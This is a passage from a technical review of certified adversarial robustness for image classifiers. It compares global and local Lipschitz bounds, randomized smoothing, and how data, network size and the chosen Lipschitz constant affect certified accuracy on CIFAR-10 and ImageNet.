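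The worry is justified if the scores have to reach fixed values. If the score must be −1 at 0 and +1 at both 1 and 10, its slope has to reach 2 between 0 and 1. A global Lipschitz constant of 2 certifies a radius of only 1/2 at all three points. A local bound would certify a larger radius at 10, since the score can be flat around it.

Lassance and colleagues counted the pairs of training images that are incompatible with a given Lipschitz constant, assuming that the network outputs exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. They concluded that training error can't reach zero unless the constant is large, for example above 4. This agrees with CIFAR-10's ℓ∞ separation of 0.212, because an output that changes by 1 over that distance needs a constant of about 4.7.

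However, a constant of 4.7 is not a problem. A classifier with this constant and a margin of 1 has a certified radius of 1/(2 × 4.7), or about 0.106. No classifier can guarantee a larger radius for both images in the closest pair.

If the scores don't have to reach fixed values, the closest pair of images with different labels limits only the radius that can be guaranteed for every image. The distance-based classifier built from the CIFAR-10 training images certifies each of them within a radius of half its distance to the nearest one with a different label. This radius is 0.106 for the closest pair but averages about 0.24.

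Lassance and colleagues also compared trained networks. One with a strict global constraint on its slope mislabelled 20.9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 11.9% for an ordinary network and 12.8% for an adversarially trained one. They attributed its higher error rate to a conflict between the constraint and the training data, but that conflict exists only for outputs of exactly 0 and 1. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the networks had different architectures. A network trained with a looser penalty on its global slope mislabelled only 10.2%.

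### Where the choice matters in practice

The equivalence does not limit how large a network has to be. A signed distance can be more complicated than the classifier it comes from. For example, suppose a point in the plane is positive if both its coordinates are positive. The smaller coordinate is a 1-Lipschitz score with the right sign, and a tiny network can compute it. At (−3, −4), this score certifies a radius of 4, but the nearest positive points are around the origin, 5 away. The exact signed distance is curved in that part of the plane, so a piecewise linear network can only approximate it. A local bound lets a network keep a simple score that is steep where there are no data. Leino and colleagues also accept that training may not find the networks in their theorem.

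#### Loose bounds

Ordinary training usually leaves the product of the layers' constants far too high to be a useful global bound. Leino and colleagues dealt with this by making the bound part of training. They add an extra output to the network, meaning "not certified". If j is the predicted class, and K_i and K_j are upper bounds on the constants of two scores, the extra output is the largest value of

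y_i + ε · (K_i + K_j)

over all the other classes i, where y_i is the score of class i. If this exceeds the top score, a perturbation of size ε might change the label, and the network declines to give one. Since "not certified" is never the right answer, ordinary training penalizes the network for being steeper than it has to be.

The table gives the ℓ2 constants of the resulting networks. The researchers searched for steep slopes, so the last two columns are lower bounds on the true values.

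| Dataset | Product bound | Steepest slope found anywhere | Average steepest slope found near test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the product bound was above 10 million, while the steepest slopes found near test images averaged 96. Training against the bound closed most of the gap, but the bound was still several times larger than the steepest slopes found near the data.

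On CIFAR-10, the product bound certified 58.4% of test images at 36/255. The true global constant is at least as large as the steepest slope found, so a better estimate of it could raise that figure to about 64% at most. A gradient-based attack left 69.2% of the images correctly labelled, and no certification method, local or global, can certify more than that. A perfect local bound could therefore add up to 11 points for this network, and about 6 of those might come from a better global estimate.

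#### The cost of local bounds

A program can compute a global bound once, after training, and then certify any image from its scores. Leino and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds. An earlier method that combines the global bound with local information took 5.8 seconds, because it analyses the neighbourhood of every image. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) also computes a global bound only once, but it replaces the fast estimate that Leino and colleagues use in training, which isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound, with a slower calculation that is.

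Exact local constants take much more computation. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), methods that compute them work only for small networks. Estimating them by sampling slopes takes less computation but doesn't give a certificate.

### Training with local bounds

*Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a local bound that is quick enough to compute during training. If the input of a ReLU unit stays negative throughout the neighbourhood of an image, its output stays at zero and can't pass on any change, so the method deletes the unit's row and column from the adjacent weight matrices. Deleting rows and columns never increases a matrix's Lipschitz constant, so the local bound, which is the product of the reduced matrices' constants, is never greater than the global bound.

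They also capped each ReLU at a learned level, so that units with large inputs become constant too. In their worked example, the input is (1, −1, 0) and perturbations have ℓ2 norm at most 0.1. Each of the first two layers multiplies the three values by 3, 2 and 1 and then applies a ReLU capped at 1, and the last layer adds the results. The global bound is 3 × 3 × √3, or about 15.6.

The first layer's matrix maps the input to (3, −2, 0). Perturbations can't bring the first value below the cap or the second above zero, so both outputs are fixed and only the third can vary. The same happens in the second layer. The reduced matrices each have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the local bound is 1. Without the caps, the first unit in each layer could also vary, and the bound would be 12.7.

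The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10 networks with the same arrangement of eight layers, at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

| Activation and method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, global bound (Leino and colleagues) | 70.7 | 63.8 | 49.3 |
| ReLU, local bound with the same loss | 76.4 | 69.2 | 51.3 |
| MaxMin, global bound (Leino and colleagues) | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 |
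| MaxMin, global bound (orthogonal layers) | 75.3 | 67.7 | 59.2 |
| MaxMin, local bound | 77.4 | 70.4 | 60.7 |

With ReLU, the local bound added 2 points of certified accuracy and nearly 6 points of clean accuracy. Keeping the global bound and changing ReLU to MaxMin added 9 points of certified accuracy and 6 of clean accuracy. With MaxMin, the local bound beat the better global method by only 1.5 points of certified accuracy. In 2023, Prach and Lampert's globally 1-Lipschitz networks overtook it, reaching up to 63.0% certified accuracy at this radius, though their architectures were different.

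The benefit came mainly from training with the local bound. When Huang and colleagues applied their bound to a finished network trained with another method, certified accuracy rose only from 51.3% to 51.8%, whereas training with the bound raised it to 54.3%. Even in the network trained this way, the global bound alone certified 51.0% of the test images, and another 35.2% were mislabelled or successfully attacked. Only the remaining 13.8% needed a local calculation, which took an average of 137 iterations for one of the layers. When the calculation was stopped after two iterations from a random start during training, the network had 76.7% clean accuracy but only 0.5% certified accuracy.

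Researchers disagree about global bounds, partly because they are considering different kinds of networks. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes these bounds as typically too loose to capture how a network behaves. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports that the product bound can be extremely loose for ordinary deep networks but is close to the true constant for networks designed to be Lipschitz.

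Local Lipschitz bounds also depend on the size of the neighbourhood. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) gives an example in which the simplest global bound is about 3 × 10¹⁰, but the slope at the chosen input is only 0.0015. Its certified local bounds fell sharply as the neighbourhood shrank. For large neighbourhoods, the paper recommends a global method, because the local bound is close to the global constant and takes more computation.

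### Randomized smoothing as a global bound

Randomized smoothing can certify a classifier without limiting the slope of its network. It adds normally distributed noise to an image many times, has an ordinary "base" classifier label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Yang and colleagues describe this line of work as using a randomized notion of local smoothness. However, the smoothed classifier's score is globally Lipschitz after a change of scale.

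Let p(x) be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy of x the label +1, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves that when σ = 1, the function Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 whatever the base classifier is. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding value of a standard normal variable, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. For other noise levels, the 1-Lipschitz score is

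σ · Φ⁻¹(p(x)).

It is positive when most noisy copies have the label +1, and its absolute value is the certified radius. If σ = 0.25, the radius is about 0.32 when 90% of the noisy copies have the label +1 and about 0.58 when 99% do.

For example, suppose the base classifier is the step, which predicts +1 above 1/2 and −1 below it. Then p(x) = Φ((x − 1/2)/σ), so the rescaled score is exactly x − 1/2, which is the ramp.

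The change of scale also makes the certified radius larger. The same paper shows that p(x) is Lipschitz when σ = 1, with a constant of at most √(2/π), or about 0.80. But p is at most 0.5 above the tie at 0.5, so the certified radius from this constant can't exceed 0.63σ. The radius from the rescaled score has no upper limit, because Φ⁻¹(p) grows without bound as p approaches 1.

With several classes, each class has its own rescaled score, and the certified radius is half the margin. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) adds an input-dependent bound on the slope of the rescaled score.

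Unlike replacing a score with its signed distance, smoothing averages over noise and can move the decision boundary, so the smoothed classifier may label some images differently from the base classifier. A program also cannot compute p(x) exactly for a large network and must estimate it from as many as 100,000 noisy copies of the image, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

In the comparison by Leino and colleagues, smoothing certified 64.2% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 36/255, nearly 6 points more than their own network, but took over ten hours. On MNIST at a radius of 1.58, it certified 59.1%, compared with 62.8% for their network.

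## What limits trained 1-Lipschitz classifiers: size, data or training

In a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, those with different labels are at least 3.61 apart in ℓ2. Some 1-Lipschitz classifier therefore labels all of them correctly with a certified radius of about 1.8. Trained networks do much worse on test images. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the strongest results. Its best CIFAR-10 network certifies 81.7% of test images at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 55.8% at 108/255 (about 0.42).

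The table compares their LipNeXt networks with BRONet, which Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. Generated images are training images made by a diffusion model, a network that produces new images resembling those it was trained on.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Generated images | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified robust accuracy (%) |
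|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | No | 36/255 | 81.6 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 36/255 | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 36/255 | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 36/255 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 36/255 | 61.6 | 49.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 36/255 | 63.6 | 55.2 |
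| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | No | 36/255 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The clean accuracy of 92.7% on CIFAR-10 is close to the 93.81% that Yang and colleagues got with an ordinary network, although they trained it without generated images. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues report a gain of 3 points at 36/255 over earlier work. But BRONet with generated images is only half a point behind their largest network, which has 23 times as many parameters.

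### What training accuracy reveals

Comparing certified accuracy on training and test images helps to identify what limits a classifier. If a network certifies few of its training images, it may be too small, its architecture may be unable to express a suitable score, or the training algorithm may have failed to find one. If it certifies nearly all its training images but far fewer test images, it can represent a function that is robust on the training images, but that function generalizes poorly. More data is then the natural remedy, although a training method that generalizes better from the same images could also help.

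In a 2024 paper, Prach and Lampert trained two 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 passes through the data, without augmentation and with a large-margin loss. Both networks fitted the training images robustly, and one, a plain network without convolutions, certified almost all of them even at a radius of 1, about seven times the usual 36/255. Both did much worse on test images at every radius. Augmentation did not close the gap. A convolutional network trained with it certified 93% of training images and 62% of test images at 36/255.

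Prach and Lampert conclude that network size does not currently limit 1-Lipschitz classifiers on CIFAR-10. They restrict this claim to the training data now available, and expect larger networks to help once there are far more images to fit.

#### An argument that the networks are too simple

Lai and colleagues argue instead that 1-Lipschitz networks have limited complexity, which makes it hard for them to fit even their training data. They measure complexity by giving each training input a random label of +1 or −1 and finding the score function that agrees best with these labels. The Rademacher complexity is the average of label times that function's score, over many random labellings. They prove that when this complexity is low, a loss that penalizes small margins can't fall below a certain level.

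However, Rademacher complexity depends on the size of the scores. Halving every score halves the complexity but leaves the decision boundaries unchanged. A low value therefore limits how large the margins can be, as expected for 1-Lipschitz scores. It doesn't imply that the network mislabels training images or fails to certify them at a small radius. Béthune and colleagues' network was robust at a radius of 36/255 on 91% of its training images, even though the labels were random.

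The argument did lead to a useful change in training. Brau and colleagues explain that BRONet's loss function gives less reward for increasing margins that are already large, so training concentrates on images with smaller margins.

#### One architecture, two losses

A network could fit its training images and still generalize badly because of its architecture. Designers of 1-Lipschitz networks usually leave out several standard components, such as max-pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small region) and batch normalization (which rescales values within the network during training). Prach and Lampert tested this possibility by building one 1-Lipschitz architecture and training it with different versions of a loss function. The loss divides an image's scores by

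std(s) + t,

where std(s) is the standard deviation of those scores and t is a setting. It then applies cross-entropy with a margin requirement.

At t = 0, multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the loss, so training doesn't favor large margins. The network reached 93.2% clean accuracy but 0% certified accuracy. At t = 0.1, small scores remain small after the division, so the network has to produce larger ones. Clean accuracy was then 76.8% and certified accuracy 61.7%. The architecture can therefore generalize about as well as an ordinary network, but not while keeping large margins, since no value of t gave good results on both measures.

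### A problem where only robustness needs more data

The same 50,000 images could be enough to learn accurate labels but far too few to learn robust ones. Prach and Lampert prove that this can happen in an extreme form. Their construction has 23 features when there are 50,000 training examples:

1. Each of the first 22 features is +1 or −1 at random, which gives about 4.2 million combinations.
2. A fixed table assigns a label to every combination. The entries of the table come from coin flips.
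3. The last feature is a tiny number δ if the label is +1 and −δ if it is −1.

A perfectly robust classifier exists. Two inputs with different labels differ by 2 in at least one of the first 22 features, so a classifier can round each of these features to +1 or −1 and look up the label in the table. No perturbation smaller than 1 can change its answer. Learning an accurate classifier is also easy, because the sign of the last feature always gives the label.

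An attacker can set the last feature to zero with a change of only δ, so a robust classifier has to reproduce the table. 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of it. For every other combination, the examples contain no information about the label, so any learning method is right half the time on average. Its average robust accuracy is therefore at most 50.6%.

With n training examples, log₂ n + 7 features (with the logarithm rounded up) are enough to keep average robust accuracy below 51%. The number of examples needed to exceed that accuracy therefore grows exponentially with the number of features. Li and colleagues used a similar table of coin flips to prove that a robust network may have to be very large. Here, a network of any size would fail, because the training data don't contain all the labels it needs.

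The average covers every possible table, including a few with simple patterns. For instance, if the label always matched the first feature, a learner could discover this from a handful of examples. The theorem therefore shows that separated classes can be impossible to learn robustly from a realistic dataset, but it can't show that this is true of photographs.

Prach and Lampert also give a formula for how many examples are always enough under ℓ∞ attacks. If some classifier is perfectly robust at radius δ and all d features lie between 0 and 1, a nearest-neighbour classifier needs at most

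37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d

examples to reach an average of 99% robust accuracy at radius δ/2, where ⌈1/δ⌉ is 1/δ rounded up. The proof divides the input space into boxes with sides of length δ and shows that, with this many examples, a test input rarely falls in a box that contains no training input. For images of CIFAR-10's size and δ = 0.106, the formula gives 37 × 10^3,072 examples, so the guarantee has no practical use.

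### The effect of training-set size

To see whether real images behave similarly, Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They kept the total computation the same by making k times as many passes through the data when they used 1/k as many images. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy at 36/255.

The experiment was repeated on MNIST and CIFAR-100, and the results on the three datasets together suggest that certified accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as the training set grows. It stays near chance with very few images, then rises by a roughly constant amount with each doubling, and flattens as it approaches 100%. If each doubling kept adding the same amount, a network that certifies 62% of test images after training on 50,000 images would need about 2.4 million to reach 90%. The real number is probably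 higher because the curve flattens.

More computation on the same images helped much less, and the benefit shrank as training continued. After long training, networks with and without convolutions performed about equally well. Convolutions normally help a great deal with images, so this result suggests that the choice of architecture matters less for robust classification than for ordinary classification.

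The researchers suggest that certified accuracy may depend on how far each test image is from the closest training images. If images vary in k independent ways, the typical distance to the closest of n training images shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/k). They estimate k at about 28 from distances in CIFAR-10, so halving the typical distance would take about 270 million (2²⁸) times as many images. They calculate that a nearest-neighbour classifier would need at least 10³¹ training images before test images had neighbours within a distance of about 1. A network that learns general patterns should need fewer, but the estimate helps explain why progress from extra data is slow.

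#### Weak features in photographs

The constructed example is hard because the easily learned feature is too weak to survive an attack. Prach and Lampert looked for weak features in CIFAR-10 using principal components, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. They removed some of the 3,072 components from every image and trained ordinary and 1-Lipschitz networks on the rest. The table gives percentages, with certified accuracy at 36/255.

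| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified on training images | 1-Lipschitz network, certified on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 64 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 89 | 61 |
| 513–3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 65 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 94 | 93 | 62 |

An ordinary network reached 85% accuracy from components that contain only 2% of the variance, and 39% from the last 1,024 components, which contain 0.02%. The 1-Lipschitz network could barely use the components with 2% of the variance, even on its training images, because differences this small can't support a useful certificate.

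Images differ greatly along the first 16 components, and without augmentation a 1-Lipschitz network certified 97% of its training images from these components alone, but they predict the labels of new images poorly. Keeping these 16 and the weakest 2,560 gives a dataset much like the constructed example, with strong features that generalize badly and weak ones that an attacker can erase. Ordinary accuracy on this dataset was 86%, and certified accuracy was 35%.

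These experiments support Tsipras and colleagues' account of weak features, but not their conclusion that accuracy and robustness must conflict. Prach and Lampert believe that an accurate and robust classifier exists and cite human vision as proof, which Tsipras and colleagues dispute.

However, most of the gap between accurate and robust classification remains after removing the weakest 2,560 components. With only the first 512, an ordinary network still reached 91% accuracy, and the 1-Lipschitz network certified 61% of test images, almost as many as with all the components. Some of these 512 are also fairly weak, so the same explanation may apply to them, but this experiment doesn't separate them from the stronger ones.

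### Larger networks

Earlier comparisons gave little reason to expect that size alone would help much. A 236-million-parameter network with one kind of 1-Lipschitz layer certified 64.4% of CIFAR-10 test images at 36/255, and an 18-million-parameter network with another kind certified 64.3%. LiResNet, a later design by Kai Hu, Leino, Fredrikson and others, reached 69.8% with 83 million parameters. Its improvement over a network almost three times as large must have come from its design or training.

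One obstacle to building larger networks was the computation needed to keep their weight matrices orthogonal. BRONet, for example, constructs each orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters. The matrix reverses the part of its input that lies along certain learned directions and leaves the rest unchanged, which preserves the input's length. For convolutions, BRONet has to construct a separate matrix for each of many spatial frequencies.

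Hu and colleagues store orthogonal matrices directly. At each training step, the algorithm multiplies a matrix by another orthogonal matrix close to the identity matrix I. Computing this multiplier exactly is slow, but I + A + A²/2 is a good approximation when the step, described by A, is small. After each pass through the data, the algorithm replaces each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to prevent small errors from accumulating.

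They also replaced convolutions with shifts, which move some of the network's internal values by one position up, down, left or right. They proved that a convolution on a single channel (one grid of values) with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with the sign reversed. The shifts are essential for combining information from different parts of an image, and without them certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

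The faster method uses low-precision arithmetic. Brau and colleagues caution that whether the Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic used throughout the process, including training, and not just in the final certification. The certified percentages therefore assume exact arithmetic, which the computer only approximates.

#### Gains from width and depth

Hu and colleagues tested how network size affects accuracy on photographs from 400 ImageNet classes. They kept the network at 32 layers and widened it in four steps, each of which roughly doubled the number of parameters, from 64 million to 1 billion. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, gaining 1.6 to 2 points at each step with no sign of levelling off. Clean accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7%.

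Extra depth was less useful. At a fixed width, going from 8 to 32 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but 128 layers gave only 26.8%. Among networks with 1 billion parameters, the one with 32 layers did best.

These gains are on test images, and Hu and colleagues report no training accuracies, so their results don't show whether the larger networks fitted the training images better, generalized better from the same fit, or both. They say that earlier Lipschitz networks often underfit, even on CIFAR-100. This may be true of particular networks and training methods, but Prach and Lampert showed that underfitting isn't inevitable on CIFAR-10.

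The two groups' findings are compatible if the limiting factor differs between datasets. ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10 and 100 times as many classes, so a network that can fit CIFAR-10 robustly may be too small for ImageNet. Enlarging a network can also improve generalization even when the network is already large enough to fit its training images. Measuring certified accuracy on ImageNet's training images would help distinguish these possibilities.

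#### Size and data together

On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt's results allow a more direct comparison between size and data. All the accuracies in the table are percentages.

| Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
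| 256 million | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without generated images, quadrupling the number of parameters raised certified accuracy by 2 points at the smallest radius but lowered it by 2.6 points at the largest. Hu and colleagues found that further increases in size raised clean accuracy but reduced certified accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding generated images to the training data of the 256-million-parameter network raised certified accuracy by 6.0, 9.2 and 11.6 points at the three radii. Doubling the number of parameters then improved every result.

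More data therefore had a larger effect than more parameters, and the larger network was better at every radius only when it was trained on more images. Adding data alone also had limits. When Prach and Lampert added up to a million generated images without enlarging their 1-Lipschitz networks, certified accuracy rose at first, but the improvements eventually diminished.

### Generated images and a predicted ceiling

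Brau and colleagues, citing 2024 work by Altstidl and colleagues, report that certified accuracy rises steadily with the number of generated images. They also cite gains of up to 8 points from generated images in 2024 work on LiResNet.

The type of 1-Lipschitz layer made little difference when networks were trained with generated images. For the seven layer types tested, networks with 59 to 83 million parameters certified between 76.4% and 78.3% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 36/255.

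The results with generated images don't show how much robustness is possible from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images alone. The researchers who improved LiResNet in 2024 generated a million images and filtered them with a model trained on 940 million images, as Prach and Lampert point out, and the filter may have passed on knowledge that CIFAR-10 doesn't contain. Hu and colleagues used the same generated images. Generated images can also be of lower quality than real ones, which may make them less useful.

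Researchers have taken this approach furthest with adversarial training, where they measure robustness with attacks but do not certify it. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network on 300 million generated images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. According to Brau and colleagues, it reached 74% robust accuracy, and a formula fitted to such results predicts a plateau at about 90%. Reaching that plateau would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

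The 74% is not directly comparable with LipNeXt's 81.7%. Bartoldson and colleagues used ℓ∞ attacks, and the usual ℓ∞ radius on CIFAR-10 allows ℓ2 changes up to 12 times as large as 36/255. Their 74% is also an upper bound on robust accuracy, while LipNeXt's 81.7% is a lower bound.

The predicted plateau is an extrapolation far beyond any experiment, so it doesn't prove that there is a ceiling. If there is one, the distances between CIFAR-10 images don't explain it, because they are more than three times what robustness at the usual radius requires. Bartoldson and colleagues instead attribute it to attacks that change some images so that their original labels no longer fit. In a small study, they asked people to label perturbed images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human performance also levels off near 90%. If so, even the usual radius is too large for some images,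 and a classifier that agreed with people about them would be marked wrong. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem on MNIST, but at much larger radii.

### The choice of Lipschitz constant

Part of the shortfall comes from the training setup. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with different limits on its Lipschitz constant L. To certify a radius of 36/255, the margin has to be √2 × L × 36/255, or about 0.2L. The last column of the table gives accuracy under a standard set of attacks at a larger radius.

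| L | Margin needed at 36/255 | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Under attack at 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 63.14 | 55.89 | 47.45 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 78.17 | 62.12 | 51.80 |
| 16 | 3.2 | 85.49 | 47.20 | 46.14 |
| 32 | 6.4 | 86.73 | 30.83 | 41.93 |
| 128 | 25.6 | 88.55 | 0.77 | 32.76 |

Since rescaling the scores changes neither labels nor certificates, L works like the loss temperature that Béthune and colleagues studied. With L = 128, the network needs a margin of 25.6 for a certificate, but cross-entropy is already close to zero at a margin of 5 or 10, so training does little to increase the margin further. With L = 1, the network can't produce margins large enough to make the loss small, and its results are worse than with L = 4 on all three measures.

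The certificates also understate how hard these networks are to attack. At L = 128, the network certifies fewer than 1% of test images at radius 0.14, but the attacks failed on about a third of the test images at radius 0.5. Stronger attacks might succeed more often, but a low certified accuracy can still result from a loose bound as well as from a decision boundary that is too close to the images.

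Chiron and colleagues propose a method, also called LiST, that chooses L automatically. It aims for calibration, so that predictions made with 80% confidence, for example, are right 80% of the time. After each pass through the training data, it checks the network's confidence on separate images, then raises L if the network is underconfident and lowers it if overconfident. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35 whether it started at 0.01 or at 10.

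With this method, more training data appeared to reduce certified accuracy. At radius 36/255, it fell from 37.58% with 10,000 training images to 25.78% with 50,000, while clean accuracy rose from 77.36% to 86.89%. Another table in the same paper gives a certified accuracy of 34.52% for the full dataset, so the size of the drop is uncertain. This seems to contradict Prach and Lampert, who used the same dataset, norm and radius and found that certified accuracy rose with every doubling of the data.

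The difference comes mainly from L. LiST set L to 15.7 for 10,000 images and 34.7 for 50,000. In the table above, raising L from 16 to 32 on the same data reduces certified accuracy by 16 points, more than the whole drop. More data helped when L was nearly the same. The network with L fixed at 16 reached 47.20% certified accuracy after training on all 50,000 images, about 10 points more than LiST's network with 10,000 images and L = 15.7. The two training procedures differ slightly, but the gain is about 4 points per doubling of the data, close to the 5 points that Prach and Lampert measured.
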